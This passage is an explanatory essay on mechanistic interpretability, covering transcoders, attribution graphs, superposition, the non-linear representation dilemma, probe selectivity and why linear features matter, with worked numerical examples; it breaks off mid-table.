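# Why rewriting neuron computation as steps between linear features is held to count as understanding

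## What does it mean to rewrite neurons as steps between linear features?

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs by examining the computation inside it. Most recent work in the field concerns transformers, the kind of network behind today's large language models. Anyone who has a transformer's weights can print out every intermediate number in it, but the printout explains very little because the numbers belong to neurons, units that mostly respond to several unrelated things.

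The usual remedy is to re-express what the neurons compute in terms of features, which are directions in the network's internal state, and weighted connections from one feature to the next. Later work has mostly followed the version of this method in *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025). Anthropic, the AI company where they did the work, released code for it two months later. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) describes the resulting graphs as "(partially)" revealing the steps a model took. Neuronpedia, a website that hosts such graphs, has published replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind.

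### The parts of a transformer

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that ranges in length from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. The vectors then pass through a stack of blocks, each containing an attention layer and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes attention layers as moving information between token positions and MLP layers as processing it within a position. After the last block, the model converts the final vector into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the model's most likely next token.

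All the layers share one running vector at each token position, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the residual stream. A layer reads from the stream by taking weighted sums of its entries, and writes to it by adding a vector. At any depth, the stream is the original token vector plus everything that earlier layers have added at that position, and no processing happens in the stream itself.

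Any two layers are therefore directly connected, even with twenty other layers between them. Multiplying the output weights of the earlier layer by the input weights of the later one shows how strongly the later layer picks up what the earlier one wrote. Elhage and colleagues call these products virtual weights, and most of what follows depends on them. The stream combines the layers' outputs linearly, but each output is a non-linear function of what the layer read. Before reading, a layer also rescales the stream according to the stream's overall size, a step called normalisation.

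The neurons are in the MLP layers. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it through a fixed non-linear function. The simplest such function, the ReLU, outputs zero for a negative sum and leaves a positive one unchanged. The result scales the neuron's output vector, and the layer adds up the scaled vectors from all its neurons. One MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" gives the example of layer 25 in a fifty-layer model, where the neurons in the layers below outnumber the stream's dimensions by a hundred to one, as do the neurons in the layers above. All information passing from the lower neurons to the upper ones has to go through the stream's single vector.

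### Superposition and features

In some image-recognition networks, some neurons have an obvious job, such as detecting curves. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) observes that this seems to be rare in large language models, where many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Suppose one neuron fires on French verbs, on years in the 1970s and on closing brackets. We can't tell from an activation of 3.2 which of the three is present. We can only tell by looking at other neurons as well, and those also respond to several unrelated things.

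The leading explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly. An *n*-dimensional space can hold at most *n* mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with *n*. The overlap causes interference, since one active feature looks like faint activity in many others. If each feature is rarely present, few are active together, so the interference stays small and a non-linear function can filter out much of it.

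To show that this can happen, Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to store five features of differing importance in two dimensions. When the features were always present, the network represented the two most important ones in a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, the network stored four of them in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five in a pentagon. These are toy networks trained on synthetic data, and Elhage and colleagues call it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Researchers infer superposition in language models from these toy networks, from the mathematics and from the observation that many neurons respond to unrelated things.

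If superposition is the cause, then the thing to look for is the direction and not the neuron. A feature, in the sense used from here on, is a property of the input that the network represents as a direction with a strength. Where a layer holds features with directions $W_1, W_2, \ldots$ at strengths $x_1, x_2, \ldots$, its activations are the sum

$$x_1W_1 + x_2W_2 + \cdots$$

Researchers call this a linear representation. "Linear" describes only how feature strengths map to activations. For example, a network may represent sarcasm as one direction even though whether a text is sarcastic is a highly non-linear function of its words.

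There is no agreed definition of a feature. Elhage and colleagues considered counting any function of the input, but that would include arbitrary mixtures such as "cat plus car". They also considered counting only properties that humans understand, but that would exclude, for instance, an unfamiliar chemical structure that a protein-folding model might rely on. They worked with a third definition, which they admitted was slightly circular. It counts a property as a feature if a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron to it. The method below avoids the question because a training procedure produces the features and people label them afterwards.

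### Training the substitute layer

The first step of the rewriting is to build a substitute for each MLP layer. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, worked out how to do this with a transcoder, a wide and sparsely active layer that learns to reproduce the MLP layer's output from the MLP layer's input. For an input $x$ it computes

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}x + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \mathrm{TC}(x) = W_{\mathrm{dec}}z + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

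The entries of $z$ are the activations of the features. Each feature has an encoder vector, a row of $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$, which determines what it responds to, and a decoder vector, a column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$, which it adds to the output when it is active.

In form this is just another MLP layer. Width is one difference: Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, used transcoders with 163,840 features per layer on models of the open Qwen-3 family with up to 14 billion parameters. The other difference is the training objective, which has two terms:

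$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x) - \mathrm{TC}(x)\rVert_2^2 \;+\; \lambda\,\lVert z\rVert_1$$

The first term of the training loss is the output error, the squared distance between the MLP layer's output and the transcoder's. The second is the sparsity penalty, the sum of all the feature activations times a constant $\lambda$. A larger $\lambda$ leads to fewer active features but a less accurate imitation of the MLP layer. Training changes only the transcoder, not the language model. The hope is that having many features available and penalizing their activation will keep the transcoder from representing unrelated things with the same feature.

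Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts on which it is most active and at the output tokens whose logits it raises or lowers most. These labels are human judgements added to the arithmetic, and they do not always fit neatly. When Ameisen and colleagues traced how a model completes a sentence about the basketball player Michael Jordan, they found a relevant feature that fired more strongly on the word "synergy" than on his name.

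Ameisen and colleagues used a variant, the cross-layer transcoder. Its features read from the residual stream at one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The reconstruction of the MLP output at layer $\ell$ is therefore a sum over all features at or below it:

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

Training minimizes the squared errors $\lVert \hat{y}^{\ell}-y^{\ell}\rVert^2$, summed over all layers, plus a sparsity penalty. The penalty applies tanh, a function that flattens out at high values, to each activation multiplied by the length of the feature's decoder vectors. A very active feature is therefore penalized only a little more than a fairly active one, so the penalty is closer to a count of active features than the penalty in the 2024 loss was.

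Transcoders are made to cross layers because a network often strengthens the same signal over several consecutive layers, and one cross-layer feature can cover all of them. According to Hanna and Ameisen, cross-layer transcoders are generally sparser for a given error but take more compute to train and more memory to use, and they used a separate transcoder for each layer in their own work. Academic groups can now train cross-layer transcoders, at least for small models. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open software library, includes a training run for Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, that took 17 hours on one machine with eight graphics processors.

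### Swapping, correcting and freezing

Once the transcoders are trained, the researcher replaces the MLP layers with them. The result is called the replacement model, and on its own it is a rough copy of the original. The largest cross-layer transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues trained for an 18-layer test model had ten million features, of which about 88 were active per token, and its reconstructions were off by about 11.5 per cent. The replacement model built from it chose the same most likely next token as the original on half of the test prompts. The test was harder than ordinary text, because they had left out prompts on which the original was wrong or more than 80 per cent confident. Still, errors compound, because a small mistake at layer 3 gives the transcoder at layer 4 an input unlike any it was trained on.

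To study a particular prompt, the researcher therefore builds a local replacement model. They first run the original network on that prompt and record everything, then make two changes.

An error term is added as a constant at every layer and token position. It equals the MLP layer's true output minus the transcoder's output. If the MLP layer produces 5.0 in some dimension and the transcoder produces 4.7, the error term adds 0.3.

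Attention patterns and normalisation then stay frozen at their recorded values. An attention head computes a set of weights, its attention pattern, that determine how much it takes from each earlier position. It then moves information by a fixed linear map, scaled by those weights. Computing the pattern is non-linear, but with the pattern held constant, moving the information is linear. Normalisation is also linear once the number it divides by is held constant. Because the patterns are frozen, the account includes what information attention moved but not why attention moved it.

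The local replacement model's activations and outputs all match the original's exactly on the chosen prompt. This match holds by construction, so even a badly trained transcoder would achieve it, with larger error terms. The replacement could also produce the same outputs through different mechanisms. It is more informative to measure how much of the computation runs through features and how much through the error terms, which nobody can interpret. The completeness score measures how far features and tokens account for the inputs that matter most. *CLT-Forge* reports a score of about 0.95 on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. An example graph that Ameisen and colleagues made for their 18-layer model scored 0.80.

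### The edge formula and a worked case

From the local replacement model the researcher draws an attribution graph, which belongs to one prompt. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features at each position, the error terms, and the logits of the likeliest next tokens. An edge from a source node $s$ to a target node $t$ has the value

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of the source and $w_{s\to t}$ is the virtual weight between the two. In the plainest case, two features from per-layer transcoders at the same token position, the direct virtual weight is the dot product of the source's decoder vector with the target's encoder vector. It is large when the earlier feature writes in the direction to which the later one responds. If attention heads carry some of the signal, the virtual weight sums over all the linear routes from one feature to the other.

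Since everything on these routes is linear, the contributions simply add up. The input to a feature before its threshold is the sum of its incoming edges:

$$h_t = \sum_s A_{s\to t}$$

(plus a fixed bias, if the transcoder has one). The feature's activation is $h_t$ if $h_t$ exceeds the feature's threshold, and zero otherwise.

Ameisen and colleagues traced the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The example below uses this prompt, with three sources and a target feature that stands for "basketball" and has a threshold of 1.5. The numbers and the choice of sources are invented, and the error terms are assumed to contribute nothing.

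| Source feature | Activation | Virtual weight | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | 4.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| sport | 3.0 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| American football | 2.0 | −0.6 | −1.2 |

The edges sum to 2.0, which is above the threshold, so the basketball feature has an activation of 2.0. If its virtual weight to the logit for the word "basketball" is 1.5, it adds 3.0 to that logit.

If the Michael Jordan feature falls from 4.0 to 3.6, its edge and the sum both fall to 1.8, and the contribution to the logit falls from 3.0 to 2.7. Each unit of the feature adds 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 to the logit, so a person can work out the effect along the whole path by multiplying weights. But if the feature falls to 2.0, the sum is 1.0. Multiplying the weights then gives a logit contribution of 1.5, but the actual contribution is zero because the basketball feature has fallen below its threshold and switched off.

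The rewritten network is non-linear only at each feature's threshold, so "linear steps" means linear between thresholds. As long as the same features stay active, effects add and multiply. When a change pushes a feature across its threshold, the effects have to be recalculated with a different set of active features. The graph has nodes only for active features, so it doesn't show how close an inactive feature came to switching on.

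Some accounts of the method also freeze the thresholds, which Ameisen and colleagues leave active. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which applies the method to a model that takes in both images and text, lists the ReLUs among the frozen parts, so the whole network becomes linear around one input. The same kind of formula gives the edges either way, but with the thresholds frozen, the description covers only changes too small to switch any feature on or off.

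They have good reason to. Without thresholds, any number of linear steps in a row would collapse into a single linear step, and depth would add nothing. Addition shows what the thresholds are for. Suppose a feature is to fire whenever two numbers sum to 5, so on 1+4 and on 2+3, and suppose its input is a contribution from the first number plus a contribution from the second. Then

$$h(1{+}4) + h(2{+}3) = h(1{+}3) + h(2{+}4)$$

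because both sides contain the same four contributions. If both terms on the left are above the threshold, at least one on the right must be as well, and the feature fires on a wrong sum. No feature can recognise sums in one step from separate features for the two numbers. The network needs a layer of go-betweens, and Ameisen and colleagues found some in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's models. On 36+59, one feature fires when the first number ends in 6 and the second in 9, and it feeds another for sums that end in 5.

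A complete graph is too big to read. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so researchers prune the graph to the nodes and edges that most influence the output. With the default settings of Ameisen and colleagues, about a tenth of the nodes remain, and the share of behaviour explained drops by about 20 per cent. People then group similar features and name the groups.

The rewritten computation can be quite simple. Hanna and Ameisen gave the 14-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model the words "Someone who handles financial records is", and it continued with "an". In their graph, features for financial records lead to features for "accountant", those lead to features that promote "a" or "an", and these raise the logit for "an". The model represents the noun before it writes the article. A list of neuron activations for the same prompt would contain all of this information, but nobody could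 pick it out.

### What changed in 2024

Before transcoders, researchers extracted features with sparse autoencoders. These resemble transcoders, but they learn to reproduce their own input, the activations at one place in the network, through a sparse layer. The result is a list of the features present at that place, many of which people can interpret, but it doesn't show how the network computes the features at one place from those at another.

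The trouble starts when a researcher has one list of features from before an MLP layer and another from after it, and wants to know how the first gives rise to the second. Between them lies the original MLP layer with all its neurons. A feature on the far side is typically a blend of a great many neurons, each with its own non-linearity, so the connection between two features passes through all of them. Dunefsky and colleagues write the standard measure of such a connection, the earlier activation $z$ times the gradient of the later activation $z'$, as

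$$z\,\frac{\partial z'}{\partial z} = z\,\frac{\partial z'}{\partial y}\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial z}$$

where $y$ is the MLP layer's activation. The last factor changes with the input, because a different input puts different neurons into play. So the connection has no fixed strength.

In their example, an experiment on one sentence shows a feature for Polish surnames driving a later feature. The experiment cannot show whether English surnames would drive it too, or whether the later feature is inactive in some sentences where the Polish-surname feature is active. Averaging over many sentences shows a general tendency but not how important the connection is in any particular case.

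A transcoder spans the MLP layer, so its features connect the layer's input to its output without passing through the neurons. The connection between two transcoder features then has two factors, the earlier feature's activation and the dot product of its decoder vector with the later feature's encoder vector. The activation depends on the input, but the dot product is the same for every input, and researchers can compute it from the weights without running any text through the model. Dunefsky and colleagues worked from the weights in this way to find which tokens would most excite one early feature in GPT-2, and the top of the list included "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski".

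The non-linearity remains, but it has moved from the thousands of neurons between features to the features themselves, each of which has one threshold. This move is the main change made in 2024. Two earlier groups had already proposed the device itself but had not explored it in detail.

Dunefsky and colleagues tested whether replacing sparse autoencoders with transcoders reduced quality, using models of 120 million, 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters. For a given number of active features, transcoders disturbed the model's predictions no more than sparse autoencoders did, and sometimes less. In a blind rating of 50 random features of each kind, the raters found an interpretable pattern in 41 transcoder features and 38 autoencoder features, a difference too small to show that transcoders are better. The learning rate was also tuned only on transcoders, which may have held the autoencoders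 back. The results support the conclusion that little quality was lost by switching to transcoders, but only on models that were small even then.

### The claim

Nobody disputes that the sums are correct, given the transcoders, the error terms and the frozen parts. People do dispute the stronger claim that someone who has the rewritten version, with its sparse features and its steps that are linear between thresholds, understands the network's computation in a way that someone with the neuron activations does not. Four arguments support this claim. First, every later layer begins by taking weighted sums of the residual stream, so features that lie along directions are the ones the network can use. Second, the steps join into longer chains, and the same weights between features apply in many different contexts. Third, the description is shorter, because a few active features replace very many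 neurons. Fourth, a person who has the description can predict what the network will do on inputs that were not used to produce it.

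## When is a rewriting an explanation and not just another notation?

A printout of every intermediate number in a network is a complete account of what the network does. For a model with a billion parameters, it covers roughly a billion multiplications per token. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) call this full trace the straightforward explanation in *Evaluating Explanations*. If a network $f$ turns an input $x$ into an output $y$, the trace amounts to a formal proof that $f(x) = y$. The trace has no errors or gaps, so a rewriting in terms of features is only a change of notation unless it improves on the trace in some other way.

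### What the full trace lacks

Ayonrinde and Jaburi judge explanations by explanatory virtues, properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. They list fourteen, taken from four traditions in the philosophy of science. The trace has seven of them.

| Virtue | What it asks for | Does the trace have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Causal-mechanistic | A step-by-step chain from cause to effect | Yes |
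| Falsifiability | Predictions that a test could refute | Yes |
| Consistency | No internal contradictions | Yes |
| Accuracy and descriptiveness | A good fit to the data, as a whole and case by case | Yes |
| Precision and power | Narrow predictions, overall and about single cases | Yes |
| Co-explanation and unification | One account that connects many cases | No |
| Prior | Use of background theory | No |
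| Simplicity | A short description | No |
| Fruitfulness | Success on data that came in later | No |
| Hard to vary | No small edit makes the explanation better | No |
| Nomological | Appeal to general laws | No |

Several of the failures have the same cause, which is that a trace treats each input as a separate case. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define the co-explanation of an explanation $E$ as

$$\mathrm{CoEx}(E) = \log \mathbb{P}(x_1,\ldots,x_n \mid E) - \sum_i \log \mathbb{P}(x_i \mid E)$$

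The score measures how much better $E$ accounts for the observations together than one at a time. A stack of traces scores zero because the trace for one input does not help account for the next, so the two terms are equal.

An explanation $E$ is hard to vary if no small edit to it increases $\log \mathrm{Acc}(E) - k(E)$, its log accuracy minus its complexity. The trace doesn't meet this condition, because rounding off one weight shortens it and usually leaves the network's performance unchanged.

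A trace covers one input and can't be used to predict the output on others. Anyone who has the trace also has the weights, though, and can predict the output on any new input perfectly, but only by running the network. So prediction counts towards the fruitfulness of features only if a person can make it from the description.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi rank simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary as the most important virtues, and the trace has none of the three.

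### Valid explanations and good ones

In a companion paper, *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) define the field by the kind of explanation its researchers look for. They say a valid explanation has to meet four conditions.

An explanation must be model-level, meaning it concerns the network itself rather than surrounding software that may sample from its outputs or give it tools. It must be ontic, meaning it refers to things that exist in the model rather than convenient fictions. It must also be causal-mechanistic. "The rod expanded because all metals expand when heated" cites a true law, but a causal-mechanistic explanation would describe how the atoms vibrate harder and move further apart. Finally, it must be falsifiable, meaning it yields predictions that could turn out wrong.

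The trace meets all four conditions, so although the definition separates mechanistic interpretability from neighbouring kinds of research, it doesn't separate good explanations from useless ones.

The trace meets the ontic condition better than its rivals do, because nobody doubts that neuron activations exist. But researchers posit features, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare them to subatomic particles, which physicists also had to infer from observations. They defend the reality of features with the "no miracles" argument from the philosophy of science. If an explanation predicts the activations at each layer, and the things it posits respond to interventions as they should, it would be a remarkable coincidence if the explanation described nothing real. Ayonrinde and Jaburi want this argument to support mechanistic faithfulness (which they call explanatory faithfulness), meaning that the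 explanation works by the same steps as the network and doesn't merely give the same outputs.

Predictions support the argument only if they could have failed. A local replacement model matches the original by construction, so that match doesn't count as evidence. The argument is also weaker when several incompatible explanations pass the same test.

### Two older doubts

Neuroscientists have worried for some time that complete access to a system might not bring understanding. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) used the standard methods of their field to study a simulated 1970s chip running three video games. When they removed transistors one at a time, some removals stopped one game and left the others running. A transistor that only Donkey Kong needs does a small piece of logic on which that game happens to depend, so an analyst would be wrong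 to conclude that the transistor's function is to produce Donkey Kong.

An engineer understands the chip in levels. Transistors make up logic gates, gates make up adders and registers, and these carry out instructions. An adder does the same thing whichever game is running. Someone who switches off a feature and sees one answer change has learned about as much as the analyst who disabled a transistor. They know that the part matters for this behaviour, but not yet what it does.

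Lillicrap and Kording (2019) noted in *What Does It Mean to Understand a Neural Network?* that fewer than a hundred lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, but the trained network has millions of weights. They concluded that the code is far easier to understand than the network it produces. The code is a short and true description of the training, but it can't explain why the network mistook a particular husky for a wolf.

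The trained network may have no comparably short description. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the term "explanatory optimism" for the opposite conjecture, that people can understand most of what matters in such a network's behaviour. They regard it as a precondition for the field but don't argue that it is true.

### What has to be added to a trace

A shorter description addresses the trace's most obvious fault, its length. Ayonrinde and Jaburi follow the philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld in linking understanding to compression, since a regularity lets one short statement cover many observations. But they point out that a zip file doesn't obviously give more understanding than the original file. It has to be unpacked before anyone can use it. To explain the computation, a short description must be one that a person can use as it stands.

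A rewriting in features should let a person combine the effect of A on B with the effect of B on C to get from A to C without going back to the neurons. The trace already allows this kind of composition, because each line follows from earlier lines, but it is hard to preserve when dropping most of the lines. One crude method sorts a network's inputs into clusters and uses the network's behaviour on a typical member of each cluster to stand in for the rest. The result is short and testable, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi reject it as a mechanistic explanation because it has no causal chain.

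Taken alone, however, an attribution graph is a shorter trace with labels, and a collection of such graphs would be no more unified than a collection of traces. The graphs would be more unified if the same features, with the same weights between them, recurred across many of them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi find current work on circuits weak on this point, since most of it studies individual circuits and gives no special credit to two explanations that share parts. They mention one encouraging case, induction heads, a type of attention head that models reuse for many tasks.

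A short account with reusable steps could still be false. Testing its predictions on new inputs guards against this, but accurate prediction isn't enough for an explanation either. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare a black-box predictor to an oracle whose prophecies people may reasonably trust because of its record, without learning why they come true.

### Why the translation has to stay simple

Describing a network in terms of features requires a rule for reading those features off its activations. If the rule can be arbitrarily complicated, it can do the network's computation itself. A simple description will then fit, but it will describe what the rule computes instead of what the network computes.

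*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved a version of this for causal abstraction, a method that matches a network to a simpler algorithm by intervening on both. In one example, two people find something, one of them gives it to the other, and the task is to name the recipient. A simple algorithm for this task has one internal variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB ("A and B … A gave it to B") or ABBA. The algorithm answers B for ABAB and A for ABBA.

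Researchers test whether a network works this way with an alignment map, a reversible translation of the network's hidden state into new coordinates, some of which stand for the variable. They run the network on an ABAB sentence and on an ABBA sentence. Then they copy the variable's coordinates from the ABBA run into the ABAB run, translate back and let the network finish. The same swap in the algorithm changes the answer from B to A, so the network's answer should change too. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps in which the network and the algorithm give the same answer.

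The theorem of Sutter and colleagues rests on five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as finite strings of text are.
- Different inputs produce different hidden states at every layer.
- At every layer, some hidden state leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough room to lay out the algorithm's steps in order.
- The network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, any algorithm that solves the task can be matched to the network perfectly, whatever the network does inside. The match uses a map that works roughly like a look-up table. Every input has its own hidden state, so the map can assign to each state the values that the algorithm's variables have on that input. After a swap changes those values, the map can turn them back into a hidden state that leads to the algorithm's answer, because some such state exists. Sutter and colleagues describe such a map as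 extreme overfitting, since it needs perfect information about the network. They also concede that the second and third assumptions can fail, although both seem to hold well enough in practice.

A map that provably exists may still be impossible to find in practice, so they trained some. They gave a small three-layer network the task of judging whether two pairs of vectors agree, meaning that both pairs match or neither does. The natural algorithm compares the vectors in each pair and then compares the two results. With a linear map, the network's fit with this algorithm dropped substantially at the third layer, and a researcher would conclude that the comparisons were no longer easily accessible there. With a non-linear map, the fit was close to perfect at every layer, so that conclusion no longer followed. The most complex map still reached a fit of over 80 per cent on a network with random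 weights, which had learned nothing.

One odd algorithm, which begins by copying the first vector, did fail to match, staying near 50 per cent under every map. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their non-linear map was too small for it.

They then tested the name task on Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task, yet they could align the algorithm to models of every size. With a non-linear map, the score was 100 per cent on models with random weights. An untrained model has no method for doing the task, so the map must have supplied one.

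On the 410-million-parameter model, linear maps came close to a perfect score only at the end of training, and their score rose roughly as the model's own accuracy did. An eight-layer non-linear map scored nearly perfectly from the first step of training to the last, so its score couldn't be used to tell what the model had learned.

Testing a learned map on unfamiliar inputs, like requiring it to be simple, helps guard against mistaking a new notation for an explanation. When Sutter and colleagues tested a map on sentences with names it had not seen in training, the score was low. The map had captured something about particular names but nothing general about how the model handles names. Tests on held-out sentences with familiar names had not revealed this.

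### Control tasks for probes

Researchers had the same argument some years earlier about probes, which are small models that learn to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's activations. High accuracy may mean that the network represents parts of speech, or only that the probe has learned to infer them.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to check whether a probe's accuracy comes from memorisation. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which it kept in every sentence. Because the tags are random, a probe can only get them right by memorising them. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random one. They tested this on ELMo, a language model from before transformers became standard, with tagging 45 parts of speech as the real task.

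| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One small hidden layer | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags. But the large non-linear probe could learn almost any tagging, so its 97.3 per cent accuracy is little evidence about ELMo. The linear probe's result is more informative, but that probe also memorised a great deal, since it got 71.2 per cent of random tags right.

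Selectivity also changes comparisons between networks. A linear probe was almost as accurate on an untrained network (96.3 per cent) as on ELMo's second layer (96.6 per cent), so accuracy alone would suggest that training contributed almost nothing. But selectivity was only 20.6 on the untrained network, compared with 31.4 on ELMo's second layer. Hewitt and Liang conclude that the probe on the untrained network relied much more on recognising individual words.

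The non-linear probe often mislabelled the "Systems" in a company name as a plural proper noun. Hewitt and Liang suspect that it separately picked up signs that the word was plural and that it was a name, then combined them, which a linear probe is less able to do. If they are right, the probe partly constructed the category itself.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for a baseline but objects to using control tasks. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task always gives it the same tag, which makes the task fairly trivial and unlike language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that scored 74.48 per cent on random tags, 19.80 points below its score on real ones. By that measure it was the least selective probe in the comparison, but other evidence in the same paper suggested the opposite. The problem may be that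 control tasks assign random tags to real words, so a network that represents which word it is looking at already has much of the information the task requires.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still presents selectivity as the check on a probe's accuracy, and newer work designs the control around the particular shortcut a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning will succeed when patched into the model. States from earlier positions succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by recognising the position. One control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes scored higher than this control, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other, on a scale where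 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### The dog head

Even a linear translation can be wrong about which features a layer detects. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, has given an example. Suppose one layer of an image network has separate detectors for snouts and fur, and a later layer combines them to detect dog heads. A linear probe for "dog head" will work well on the earlier layer, though that layer has no dog-head detector.

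Suppose the snout and fur detectors each output 1 when they detect their feature and 0 otherwise, and the probe adds the two outputs. The sum is 2 for a dog, 1 for a fur rug and 0 for a car, so a threshold of 1.5 picks out the dogs. The probe needs only this addition and threshold to carry out the step that the network performs later.

A control task would not reveal this, because a probe with two weights has almost no capacity to memorise random labels. Interventions may not reveal it either. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three conditions from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding for saying that activations represent a property. The activations must carry information about the property, the network must use that information, and altering the activations must be able to make the network misrepresent the property. The sum of snout and fur could meet all three conditions, because it predicts dogs,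 deleting it would impair the later dog-head detector, and adding it to the activations for a picture of a car could well make that detector fire.

The rug is a better clue because a real dog-head feature should be near zero on it, while the sum is at half strength. This difference is visible in the probe's score before the cut-off, on inputs that contain only one of the parts, but not in the probe's accuracy.

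Transcoders learn their features without labelled examples, so no one chooses in advance that a feature should represent dog heads. Training may still merge things that the network keeps separate, because the sparsity penalty is lower when one feature represents a common combination than when two features represent its parts.

### What a linear restriction buys

Restricting the translation to weighted sums, with at most one threshold per feature, limits how much of the computation the translation can do. The match can therefore fail, as it did for linear maps on models that had not yet learned the name task. An unrestricted map can't fail this way, so its success is not evidence of anything.

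The restriction does not prevent every kind of cheating. The linear maps of Sutter and colleagues sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy, which they take as a sign that even these maps may have learned some of the task. A transcoder's width gives it further freedom. Each feature is simple, but there may be hundreds of thousands of them, and in the extreme case a transcoder could have one feature for every familiar kind of input and become a look-up table. Ayonrinde and Jaburi make the related complaint that researchers tend to enlarge a sparse autoencoder's set of features without clear justification. They regard this as a sign that the explanations are too easy to vary.

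A linear translation will miss anything a network stores in a form that no weighted sum can recover. Hewitt and Liang saw signs of this in ELMo. Among probes trained to predict grammatical dependencies between words, the most accurate were non-linear, even after tuning for selectivity.

The deeper objection is that linearity is an assumption about how networks store information. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use sparse autoencoders as an example of a method that depends on theory despite appearing not to, since anyone who trains one has already assumed that features are sparse and linear. They don't count this against the method, because no method can separate a network's concepts without some prior assumption, but they ask for reasons to think this assumption is a good one.

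Of the maps Sutter and colleagues tested, only the linear ones tracked the model's learning. This inclines them to think the information is linear, but they admit they found no formal argument for that conclusion. They advise using linear maps where there is independent reason to expect linear features. The way a network's own layers read the residual stream is a better candidate for such a reason than a good fit from a linear map, which could only have found linear features.

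## Can later layers read only linear structure?

The case for expecting linear features starts with how a neuron treats its input. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues start from the weighted sum that each neuron takes before its non-linear function acts. If the layer's input is a linear representation, $h = x_1W_1 + x_2W_2 + \cdots$, a neuron with input weights $w$ first computes

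$$w\cdot h = x_1(w\cdot W_1) + x_2(w\cdot W_2) + \cdots$$

Each feature $i$ contributes its strength times a fixed number, $w\cdot W_i$. If $w\cdot W_1$ is 1 and the other products are close to zero, the neuron picks out the first feature, and it does so with the same weights on every input. If $w\cdot W_1$ is −1, the feature inhibits the neuron. If the network had stored the first feature in a non-linear form, the neuron could not pick it out in a single step.

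Elhage and colleagues give two other reasons to expect linear representations. A neuron whose weights form a template fires more strongly the better the input matches it, so simple layers tend to produce linear features. Linear features may also let a network generalise from fewer examples. But they concede that a network can store information non-linearly and retrieve it over several layers. Their intuition is that this is usually inefficient.

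### XOR takes one more layer

It would be easy to shorten the argument to "later layers can read only linear structure", but that is false. Let $x$ and $y$ be two features, each either 0 or 1, which the network stores along separate directions. Their XOR is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. No weighted sum of $x$ and $y$ can detect this, even with a constant added and a threshold applied afterwards, for the same reason that no feature could recognise sums to 5 in one step. For any $s(x,y) = ax + by + c$,

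$$s(0,0) + s(1,1) = s(1,0) + s(0,1)$$

so the two terms on the right can't both be above the threshold while the two on the left stay at or below it.

Two neurons in one MLP layer can compute it, however:

$$\mathrm{XOR}(x,y) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x+y) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x+y-1)$$

| $x$ | $y$ | $\mathrm{ReLU}(x+y)$ | $\mathrm{ReLU}(x+y-1)$ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
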